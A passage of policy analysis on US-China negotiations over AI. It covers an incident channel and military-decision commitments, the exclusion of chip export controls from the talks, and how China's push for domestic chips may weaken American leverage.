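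The official accounts contain no Chinese threat of sabotage or escalation over AI, though Beijing could have made one privately. The results suggest that neither government was under much pressure. Neither had to give up any of its share to get an incident channel or a promise about military decisions. The two governments left out chips, the subject on which their interests conflict most. Stanciuc reports that the September talks on the alert system excluded export controls, and a Council on Foreign Relations analysis found that the trade board announced in Beijing also seemed to exclude AI and semiconductors.

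The United States may not be able to offer chips as a concession forever. Bessent said in November that China was ordering very few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy with a license, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds sooner, it will expect to do better without a deal, and American negotiators will have less to trade for its restraint.
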